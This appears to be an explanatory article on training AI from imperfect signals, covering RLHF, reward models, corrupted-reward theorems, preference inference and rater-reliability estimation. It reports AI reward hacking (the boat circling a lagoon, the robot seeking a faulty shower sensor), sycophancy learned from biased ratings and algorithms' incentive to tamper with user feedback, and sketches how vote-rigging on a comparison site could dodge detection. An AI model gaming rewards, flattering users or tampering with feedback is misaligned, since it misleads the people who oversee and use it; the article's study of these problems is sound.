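# Learning without a reliable measure of success: telling good training signals from bad, and how user ratings get gamed

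## Why a chatbot has no exact score to train on

Engineers train many artificial-intelligence systems by feedback. The system produces some behaviour, the behaviour receives a score or label, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make well-scored behaviour more common. Any score, label, rating or comparison used this way is a training signal. Some tasks have an exact signal, but open-ended tasks, especially conversation, do not. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT therefore train on thumbs-up clicks, paid judgements, votes and the judgements of other models. These substitutes contain errors, and researchers study whether a learner can find them and how they affect its behaviour if it cannot.

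Chess provides an exact signal. The rules determine whether a game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so a developer can have two versions of a program play a thousand games and count the points. The score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the moves.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job and open a restaurant with a friend. The chatbot could ask about savings, warn that the friendship may not survive the business, or offer warm encouragement. The best reply depends on facts the chatbot may not have, on how much the person values security, and on events years away. No formula can rank these replies correctly. Lambert says in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that nobody can write a clearly defined loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise) for what people want from a model's outputs.

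Part of the problem is that people's preferences may not fit a single score. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey a few conditions, a single number, called utility, can represent them. One condition is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying Lambert's RLHF Book points out that chatbot training relies on this result although essentially none of its conditions hold. Preferences change while people are still labelling and depend on how a question is framed, and on complex matters a person can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

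The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for it, such as the share of replies that earn a thumbs-up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts a proxy as misspecified when it doesn't rank outputs in the same order as the true objective would. The order matters more than the numbers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every output's score. The scores are all wrong, but picking the highest-scoring output does no harm because the ranking is still right.

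Whether a learner can notice that its signal is wrong is a separate question from what happens if it optimises the signal anyway. A learner with Wahi's inflated scorer might never discover the error, but the error would do it no harm. A company may know that users tend to reward agreeable replies and still train on their clicks because it has nothing better. Knowing about the fault does not protect the company from reward hacking, in which a system scores high on the proxy through behaviour that does not serve the true objective.

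### What developers measure instead

The easiest evidence to collect comes from users. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records one person's approval or disapproval of one reply at one moment, and few people bother to give one. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined Cider Chat, a chat assistant for programmers, and found such ratings on only about 200 turns of conversation, or 0.6 per cent. Ratings that sparse may reflect the opinions of the people who click more than those of users in general.

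What users write next is more plentiful but harder to interpret. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from user feedback, first checks whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort all count as unclear. Only a clear verdict then receives a score, from 100 for exactly right down to 0 for wrong. Even a clear verdict may teach the model little. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) trained models on feedback found inside conversations, and their scores rose on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, but not on a harder benchmark.

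Engagement metrics record what users do. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with two such metrics in mind. Breadth is the average share of periods in a test week in which a user engages. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage. The team also trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Engagement may be close to what the designers of an entertaining character want, but it is a poor guide to the quality of advice, since a person who has just received a good answer has little reason to keep chatting.

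Developers who want more control pay people to compare replies. Lambert explains that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. An annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and marks a preference, perhaps on a scale of five or eight steps, which training commonly reduces to which reply was preferred. The work is expensive, and Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. A comparison also measures only relative merit, so both replies may be wrong, and the label does not record the annotator's reason. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the example of a prompt asking for the name of South Africa's president. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The preferred reply names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the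 user should check recent sources. The label alone doesn't show whether the rater rewarded the correct name or the careful tone.

Public votes work the same way, except that the raters are unpaid strangers. On the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and choose one or declare a tie. The results measure which model the site's visitors prefer on the prompts they happen to enter.

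A language model can also replace the annotator. This is faster and cheaper, but as Wang and colleagues argue, the training signal then approximates another model's approximation of human values and inherits that model's blind spots.

Automatic checks come closest to the clear result of a chess game. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run a piece of code against tests. Lambert gives a simpler example, a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the first letters, but not whether anyone would want to read the poem. Even in mathematics, a check on the final answer doesn't examine the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets full marks.

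Companies mix these signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that ChatGPT is trained on several rewards, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and that the relative weights shape the model's behaviour. No exact score exists for choosing those weights either, and OpenAI calls the choice of signals "a difficult question".

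### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to train a model on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that developers have already trained to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning terms, this model is a policy, which is a rule for choosing behaviour. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to each possible reply.

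The developers feed the model a large set of prompts and sample two or more replies to each. Human raters then mark which reply they prefer. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) states that nobody can observe the human reward directly. The developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to assign each reply a score that would explain the raters' choices.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If reply A has score r(A) and reply B has score r(B), the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

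P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 gives 0.73. The model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. A lead of two points would raise that to 88, and equal scores give an even split. Because only the difference enters the formula, adding 50 to both scores changes nothing, and a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself, unlike a win at chess.

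Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score replies that no person has seen, which makes it useful for training.

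The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that rater error is random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that it corresponds to one particular choice of random noise, the Gumbel distribution. In effect, each reply has a true score, the rater perceives that score plus noise, and the rater picks the reply that seems better. This accounts for occasional mistakes but not for a whole population of raters who prefer longer answers regardless of content. The fitting procedure cannot separate that preference from quality, so longer answers get higher scores. The basic model also gives all raters the same underlying scores, and it cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because no three scores can be ordered that way.

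The last step trains the policy against the reward model. The training algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply that the policy produces, and E[r(x, y)] is the average score the reward model gives to such replies. The second term is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this step. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

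In practice, training software subtracts the penalty from each reply's score, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes. The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference to give a reply, that logarithm is about 3.0. With β at 0.1, a score of 2.0 then becomes 1.7.

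The objective also has an exact solution, in which each reply's probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Suppose A and B from the example are the only possible replies and start out equally likely. With β at 1, the best policy gives A 73 per cent of the time, exactly as often as raters prefer it. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of A rise to about 22,000 to 1. The raters' preference is still mild, but the smaller β weakens the penalty for moving away from the old probabilities, so the policy chooses A almost every time.

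Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons. It still assumes the same Bradley-Terry link between scores and choices. Neither method's equations include the true objective, which influences training only through the people who made the comparisons.

### Noise, bias and manipulation

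Random noise is the least harmful fault a training signal can have. At Meta, three annotators independently judged the same pairs of replies. Nie and colleagues trained one reward model only on the pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one annotator's label picked at random. The first model matched unanimous verdicts 70.9 per cent of the time and the second 71.0 per cent, up from 66.8 per cent before training. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because dropping the contested pairs also left the first model with less data. Still, the result fits the statistical expectation that errors in no particular direction largely cancel over many examples.

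Noise did more damage to the measurement of progress. The same two models showed a gain of four points on the unanimous test set, but about one point or none on a test set with one random label per pair. Some of the disagreement between annotators may not be error. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in their values as well as in attention and expertise, and two people who want different things from a chatbot can both be reporting accurately.

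Collecting more ratings does not cancel out a systematic bias, even when users rate carefully and honestly. Meta's users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model that learns to predict thumbs-up from such data learns that friendly goodbyes are good replies. Nie and colleagues connect this pattern with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

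Deliberate manipulation pushes ratings in one direction, as a bias would, but the people behind it can react to a defence. For example, the maker of a chatbot could recruit two hundred people to vote on a public comparison site. The site hides the models' names, but the recruits could learn to recognise their employer's model by its phrasing and vote for it whenever it comes up. Each vote would look like an ordinary preference. If the site started discarding accounts that always favour one model, the recruits could vote honestly on every pairing without their employer's model, build up a respectable record, and vote dishonestly only where the ranking is close.

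## Why a reward signal cannot reveal its own errors

A learner in training usually has only the scores, unlike a comparison site, which can look into who cast the votes it suspects are rigged. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what such a learner can work out if some of the scores may be wrong.

One example is a house robot with faulty wiring. When the robot stands in the shower, its reward sensor short-circuits and reads the maximum reward. In a real experiment, an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, though it lost every race.

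### True reward, observed reward and regret

Everitt and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. At each step the world is in one of a finite number of states. The learner chooses an action, and the state and the action together fix the probabilities of the next state. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which stands for what the designers want. The learner never sees it. It sees an observed reward R̂(s), given by

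R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

where C_s is the corruption function for that state. In a sound state, C_s leaves the reward as it is. In the shower, C_s turns every true reward into 1. The corruption is a fixed rule and not random noise, so a thousand visits to the shower produce the same wrong reading a thousand times.

A policy's regret is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy that someone who knew the world could have chosen. If the best policy collects 80 over a hundred steps and the robot collects 30, the robot's regret is 50. The worst-case regret is the policy's largest regret across all the worlds that might be the real one.

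### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the robot can bake cakes, for an observed reward of 0.8, or stand in the shower, for an observed reward of 1. In the world its designers have in mind, the cakes are worth 0.8 and the shower is worth nothing. But the same readings could come from a world in which the shower is worth 1 and the cakes are worth 0.2, with a fault that inflates the cake reading. Over a hundred steps, always showering gives a regret of 80 in the first world, and so does always baking in the second. The safest plan is to divide the time equally, which gives a regret of 40 in both. More experience doesn't help the robot work out which world it is in, because both always produce the same readings.

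Everitt and colleagues prove the general case by building such a twin for every possible world. They replace each true reward r with 1 − r and change the corruption function so that the learner observes exactly what it did before. Any policy therefore behaves identically in the two worlds, and its true rewards in them add up to 1 per step. This makes the best policy in one world the worst in the other, so any policy's regrets in the two worlds add up to the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. At least one of those regrets must be half the gap or more. Everitt and colleagues apply this to the world with the widest gap and conclude that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum possible.

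They call this a No Free Lunch theorem, after earlier results of that name about optimisation. It holds when every reward function and every corruption function is possible. They say the result is not surprising, since the observed reward then has no connection with the true one. The theorem is useful because it shows that anyone who proposes to learn from doubtful scores has to say how they assume those scores are connected to the true reward.

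### Why knowing about the fault may not be enough

An obvious assumption is that most scores are right. Everitt and colleagues assume the designers can guarantee that some states are safe, meaning free of corruption, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the learner can get from any state to any other and stay in any of them, and high true rewards are common.

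Even then, a careful Bayesian learner can fail. Such a learner starts with a probability for each possible world and revises these probabilities as readings come in. It allows for corruption and treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, so it would avoid the shower if it concluded that the shower's reading was false.

Suppose there are ten risky rooms, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. After visiting them all, the robot settles in the room it believes is best, say the one that reads 0.9, because it distrusts a perfect score. If that room is really worth 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 is really worth 1.0, only two rooms are corrupt and the readings are the same as before, so the robot makes the same choice and loses 0.9 at every step. If it had chosen a different room, a different pair of corrupt rooms would have caused the same loss. In general,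 the loss per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With a hundred rooms, two of them corrupt, the loss is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

The proof covers nearly all starting beliefs, but for the Bayesian learner it needs the corruption to fall on exactly the wrong room, which may be unlikely. For a learner that simply maximises observed reward, the bad case is much less contrived. An inflated reading makes a room more attractive, so that learner seeks out the errors that do the most harm. (Choosing at random among the high-scoring rooms, a method called quantilisation, limits the damage.)

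### Learning about the shower from the kitchen

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner finds out about a state's reward only while it is in that state. The robot has to judge the value of being in the shower using a sensor that the water has short-circuited. If it could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful, the short circuit would not affect the answer. Everitt and colleagues use the term "decoupled reinforcement learning" for setups where the learner can get information about a state's reward from outside that state.

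Everitt and colleagues' smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary learner visits both and observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Either observation could be false, but not both, so three possibilities remain for the true rewards. A decoupled learner can get information about both states from each of them. If it observes 0 for the first state and 1 for the second from both places, those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

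The theorem generalises this. Suppose that reports received in a safe state are always true, that at most q of the other states ever give a false report, and that the learner can travel between any two states in a limited expected time. For any countable collection of possible worlds that meet these conditions, some policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state s′, either

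- the learner can observe the reward of s′ from at least one safe state, or
- the learner can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

The second condition works by majority vote. If two states may be corrupt, five reports are enough, because at least three are correct and the correct ones agree. Four reports could split evenly. The learner needs to know only the maximum number of states that could be corrupt, not which ones they are.

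A finite number of steps can still be very large. The limit in the proof is 4·D·|A|^(2D)·|S|³ steps, where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions and D is the largest expected number of steps between any two states by the quickest route. With ten states, four actions and a D of five, the limit is about 21 billion steps. The policy in the proof explores randomly, so a better policy could be much quicker.

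The theorem doesn't help with ordinary reinforcement learning, where each state is observed only from itself, because one is more than 2q only when q is zero. Learning by watching an expert is a borderline case, because an expert's actions mostly give information about states close by. Everitt and colleagues put more trust in stories, which people can tell anywhere about anything, and in careful human evaluations that the robot receives in the laboratory. They think a mixture of sources is safest.

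All of this depends on the error coming from where the learner receives the report, as with a wet sensor. If the error comes from the thing being judged, adding observers doesn't help. Meta's users gave a thumbs-up to friendly goodbyes wherever they were, so a majority vote among five of them would repeat the error. Everitt and colleagues accept that mistaken human evaluations probably need different assumptions from sensor faults. If the errors can be consistent everywhere, the impossibility result applies again, because the learner can't tell a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in the same way.

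*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) later turned decoupling into a training method. It showed that standard algorithms have an incentive to tamper with the user's feedback. In its alternative, the user approves or rejects an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes, so an action that tampers with the feedback no longer raises its own score. This guarantee requires that tampering add the same amount to the feedback whichever action the user is asked about, which the paper describes as a strong assumption. The assumption would fail if the agent persuaded the user to favour one kind of action.

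### What people want and how they err

A learner could also ignore scores and infer what people want from what they do, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. But people make mistakes. If a man on a diet eats a second slice of cake, he may have wanted the cake more than the diet, or wanted the diet more and given in.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things. The reward function R is what the person wants. The planner p is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The person's policy π, meaning what he or she would do in every situation, is then

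π = p(R)

The learner has to recover the reward function R from the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that it already knows π completely, so further observation would add nothing. Every reward function still fits the evidence, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π. The learner is then no better off than one with an arbitrarily corrupted reward, and the half-maximum bound on regret applies again.

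This result holds even if the learner prefers simple explanations, which is usually enough to weaken results of this sort. Scientists, for example, get by with smooth curves even though infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. Armstrong and Mindermann gave the learner such a preference, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. One very short explanation is that the person wants nothing and simply behaves as π dictates. Another is that every action, cake included, is exactly what the person wants at that moment. A program for either is barely longer than a program for π alone. No explanation can be much shorter than the program for π, because running the planner on the reward function has to produce π.

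A worse case is the true explanation with both halves reversed. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

On this reading, the dieter wants to be ill and unhappy but pursues those goals so badly that he keeps ending up fairly well. The reversed pair predicts everything he does as accurately as the true one, and its program needs little more than two extra minus signs. A machine that adopted the reversed pair and tried to help him would work against everything he cares about.

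Armstrong and Mindermann give a smaller example from poker. Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he does hold them. The two motives are exact opposites, but each leads to the same call when combined with a suitable way of judging Bob's hand.

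The argument has two weaknesses. First, program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the true explanation the shortest. The results therefore hold only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. Second, the claim that the true explanation is much longer than the silly ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting how much detail a full account of human bias would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. The argument about the reversed pair doesn't depend on this conjecture, because that pair is about as simple as the true pair, however complicated the true pair is.

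Physicists divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and simplicity seems to serve them well enough, so one might object that the argument proves too much. But an odd division does little harm in physics if the predictions are still correct, whereas a machine that wrongly divides behaviour into goals and mistakes goes on to pursue the wrong goals.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that even an ordinary bias can be impossible to detect from choices alone. Suppose a diner repeatedly chooses among restaurants and learns from each meal, but remembers a good meal as good with probability u and a bad meal as good with probability v. If a restaurant is good a fraction μ of the time, she will remember it as good a fraction uμ + v(1 − μ) of the time. With u at 0.9 and v at 0.3, a restaurant that is good half the time seems good 60 per cent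 of the time. An unbiased diner with the same initial beliefs and way of choosing would make the same choices with the same probabilities if the restaurant really were good 60 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which diner they are watching, however long they watch.

Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere by arranging a run of bad meals at one restaurant. This exposes a diner with confirmation bias, who discounts bad news more heavily the more confident she already is. An unbiased diner gives up on the restaurant, while a biased one who is confident enough keeps going back. The test can fail for a fixed bias like the one in the example. If v is zero, the diner recognises every bad meal as bad, as an unbiased diner would, so the observer can't use the bad meals to tell them apart.

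### Assumptions that make learning possible

Both impossibility results pair the real world with another that would produce the same data, so a learner can't tell the two apart by collecting more data of the same kind. It needs either evidence from another source or an assumption that rules out one of them.

These results describe the worst case and don't show how often signals are badly wrong. Anyone who watches the boat going round the lagoon sees at once that the score is at fault, because they know what a race is for, and the score does not contain that knowledge. People also read each other's wishes fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. One is that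 someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. They think a full list would be far too long to write by hand.

Gorman and Armstrong also simulated a recommender without such knowledge. The simulated users finish a video partly because they like it and partly because tricks such as cliffhangers hold them, but only the liking benefits them. A recommender that knew everything about the users and aimed for finished videos got about 77 per cent of its videos finished and left users worse off than if they had done something else. One that chose what users would prefer got only 46 per cent finished and left them better off. The gap follows from how they built the model, so it illustrates the danger without measuring it.

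An imperfect assumption about human error can still be useful. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) investigates exactly which errors in the assumed model of behaviour are harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

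A learner can detect corrupted rewards if true rewards change gradually between states and false ones differ sharply from those around them. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) give the learner a measure of distance between states and assume that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than that distance. They also assume that every corrupt state breaks this rule more seriously than any sound state appears to. The learner ranks the states by how badly they break the rule, then removes the worst ones until the remaining states are consistent with it. Under these assumptions, it finds every corrupt state and no others.

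A test of this detection method used a five-by-five grid. The observed rewards along the top row were 10, 9, 8, 7 and 11. Because 11 is four more than the reward one step away, the learner rejected it and substituted 6, the lowest value the sound cells allowed, which happened to be the true reward. A standard algorithm that used the observed rewards as given headed for a corrupt corner and earned 48 in true reward. With the detection step it earned 64, as much as an algorithm trained on the true rewards, but it needed about twice as many training episodes.

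The designer has to define the distance, and it's hard to see how to do that for conversation. "Take both tablets" and "don't take both tablets" are almost the same sentence but give opposite instructions. A bias that grows smoothly, such as a preference for longer answers, would also leave no spike in reward to find.

Another way to correct a reward signal is to check it against a small set of trusted data. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses human labels to correct a larger set of labels from an AI model. The more closely the two sets agree, the fewer human labels the method needs. Because the human labels are the standard, the correction cannot remove mistakes that the humans also make.

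The assumption with the neatest solution is random error at a known rate. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, consider rewards that flip at random. Suppose a good action should earn 1 and a bad one 0, but a good action earns 0 with probability e₊ and a bad one earns 1 with probability e₋. The learner replaces each observed reward with a corrected one:

observed 1 becomes (1 − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

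observed 0 becomes −e₋ / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

If e₊ is 0.2 and e₋ is 0.3, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.4 and a reward of 0 to −0.6. A good action then earns 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 on average, and a bad one earns 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0. These averages equal the true rewards, though no individual corrected reward does. Wang, Liu and Li prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still finds the best policy with these corrected rewards.

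This approach needs more data. The bound on the number of samples grows with 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)², a factor of four in this example. It becomes infinite when the two error rates add up to 1, because good and bad actions then receive a reward of 1 equally often. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to continuous rewards and to noise that can change which policy looks best.

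This doesn't contradict the No Free Lunch theorem, as Wang, Liu and Li point out, because they assume a particular kind of random noise. Their model doesn't cover the robot's shower, because the reading there is always wrong while readings elsewhere are right. In practice the learner also has to estimate the error rates. It can do this if an action's true reward is always the same, because repeated readings that disagree must then contain errors. If the true reward varies, the learner can't tell whether the readings differ because of errors or because the reward changed.

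## Estimating how reliable raters are without an answer key

Reading the same reward several times can reveal random errors, and so can having several people judge the same reply. Comparing raters this way does not require an answer key, which is a set of correct labels established independently of the raters.

### How much random error a learner can survive

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, inspectors search every traveller and label each one a smuggler or not. Sometimes they miss a hidden stash or blame the wrong person, so each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The official has a finite list of possible rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

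Suppose η is 0.4. The correct rule disagrees with a label whenever the label is wrong, which is 40 per cent of the time. A rule that misjudges 20 per cent of travellers does slightly worse. It disagrees with the correct labels on the travellers it misjudges (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12) and with the wrong labels on everyone else (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32), which makes 44 per cent. In general, if a rule misjudges a fraction d of cases,

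disagreement rate = η + d(1 − 2η)

As long as η is below one half, the correct rule has the lowest expected disagreement, and enough examples will show it.

Noisier labels require more examples. With perfect labels, the bad rule would disagree with them 20 percentage points more often than the correct rule. The gap shrinks to 4 points at 40 per cent noise and 2 points at 45 per cent. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so a noise rate of η multiplies that number by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 25 at 40 per cent noise and 100 at 45 per cent. At 50 per cent the labels are random, and no number of examples is enough.

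When η is above one half, the labels are informative again, but they favour the opposite rule. Labels that are wrong 60 per cent of the time look the same as labels for the opposite rule that are wrong 40 per cent of the time, so the official would learn to stop honest travellers. Angluin and Laird therefore assume that η is below one half. The official doesn't need to know its exact value, because the lowest disagreement rate on the list is an estimate of η.

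Testing every rule can take far too long, even for some very simple kinds of rule. Later work by Michael Kearns eased this problem by giving researchers a way to convert nearly every standard learning algorithm of this type into one that tolerates random label errors (Aslam and Decatur, 1994, *Improved Noise-Tolerant Learning and Generalized Statistical Queries*).

The errors also have to be spread evenly across the replies. Angluin and Laird give a counterexample that can be applied to a chatbot. Suppose all the chatbot's replies are good, but raters wrongly mark some as bad. One reply in ten corrects the user, and raters mark 60 per cent of those as bad, compared with 48 per cent of the others. Overall, 49.2 per cent of the labels are wrong, still less than half. But a rule that calls corrections bad and everything else good disagrees with only 47.2 per cent of the labels, so a learner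 that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will choose it over the correct one.

Deliberate errors are far more damaging than random ones. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li let an adversary who knows the right answer replace a fraction of the examples with anything. They prove that a learner can guarantee an error rate below ε only if that fraction is less than ε/(1 + ε). For a target of 10 per cent error, the limit is about 9 per cent of the examples. If the label errors were random, a learner could reach the same target with 45 per cent of its labels wrong.

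The proof again uses two worlds that the learner can't tell apart. In both, it receives replies labelled good or bad. Of every eleven labelled good, nine are plain answers, one is a joke and one is a warning. Of every eleven labelled bad, nine are insults, one is a joke and one is a warning. In one world, jokes are good and warnings are bad, and the adversary planted the "good" warning and the "bad" joke. In the other, warnings are good and jokes are bad, and the adversary planted the "good" joke and the "bad" warning. Whichever world the learner assumes it is in, it misjudges a tenth of the genuine examples if it is in the other.

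Kearns and Li also show that a learner with a finite list of rules can reach the target if the adversary controls less than about ε/4 of the examples. The learner chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, and this works whatever the planted examples are.

### Judging raters by each other

If a developer knew the correct answers, working out how often each rater errs would be simple. If the developer knew how often each rater errs, working out the most likely answers would also be simple. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate both together. Their subject was patient records, in which observers make mistakes and the patient's true response may not be available. The procedure is as follows:

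1. Guess the answer to each question, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each rater's errors. This gives a table for each rater that shows how often he or she gives each answer when the correct one is "yes", "no" and so on.
3. Work out the answers again, this time giving more weight to the raters with fewer errors. The new answers are probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

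The weights in step 3 can overturn a majority. Suppose a doctor who is right 90 per cent of the time says a patient is fit for surgery, and two doctors who are each right 60 per cent of the time say the patient isn't. If fit and unfit patients are equally common, the first opinion favours "fit" by 9 to 1. Each of the others favours "unfit" by 1.5 to 1, or 2.25 to 1 together. The probability that the patient is fit is therefore 9/(9 + 2.25), or 80 per cent. The tables also make consistently wrong raters useful, since someone who always swaps "yes" and "no" is as informative as someone who is always right, once the developer knows about the swap.

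Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation. Dawid and Skene describe it as a "slow but sure way" to find the error rates that make the recorded answers most probable.

With three raters and yes-or-no questions, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose raters 1, 2 and 3 are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time respectively, whichever answer is correct, and their errors are independent. Raters 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of the time.

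The pattern is clearer on a different scale. For each rater, let c = 2 × accuracy − 1. A perfect rater has a c of 1, a rater who flips a coin has 0, and one who is always wrong has −1. The three raters here have values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. For any two raters with independent errors,

2 × agreement − 1 = c of one rater × c of the other

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 = 0.8 × 0.6 |
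| Raters 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 = 0.8 × 0.4 |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 = 0.6 × 0.4 |

Someone who sees only the ratings can measure the agreements and use them to calculate each rater's accuracy. Multiplying the two values that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third gives the square of rater 1's c, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c is 0.8 and rater 1's accuracy is 90 per cent. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 then gives the other two raters' values of c, 0.6 and 0.4. Two raters would not be enough, because there would be only one agreement rate from which to calculate two unknown accuracies.

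The estimates need plenty of data. If raters 2 and 3 agreed on 58 questions out of 100 instead of 62, which could easily happen by chance, the same calculation would put rater 1's accuracy at 99 per cent.

A bigger problem is that 0.64 has two square roots. If rater 1's c is −0.8, the others must be −0.6 and −0.4, and the three accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Those raters would agree with each other as often as raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. To choose between the two solutions, the developer has to assume that the raters do better than chance. This is usually reasonable for questions such as whether a photograph shows a cat, but less safe for questions on which most people share a misconception.

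### Raters who make the same mistakes

Suppose raters 2 and 3 are two accounts running the same bot, which is right 60 per cent of the time, while rater 1 is still an honest person who is right 90 per cent of the time. The bots always agree with each other, and each agrees with rater 1 on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 of the questions. Doubling each pair's agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.16 for rater 1 with each bot and 1 for the two bots. Rater 1's c is then the square root of 0.16 × 0.16 / 1, which is 0.16, and each bot's c is 0.16 / 0.16 = 1.

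The method therefore rates the bots as 100 per cent accurate and the honest person as 58 per cent accurate. It treats the bots' answers as correct and measures the person's accuracy against them. The result looks correct because these accuracies reproduce all three agreement rates exactly.

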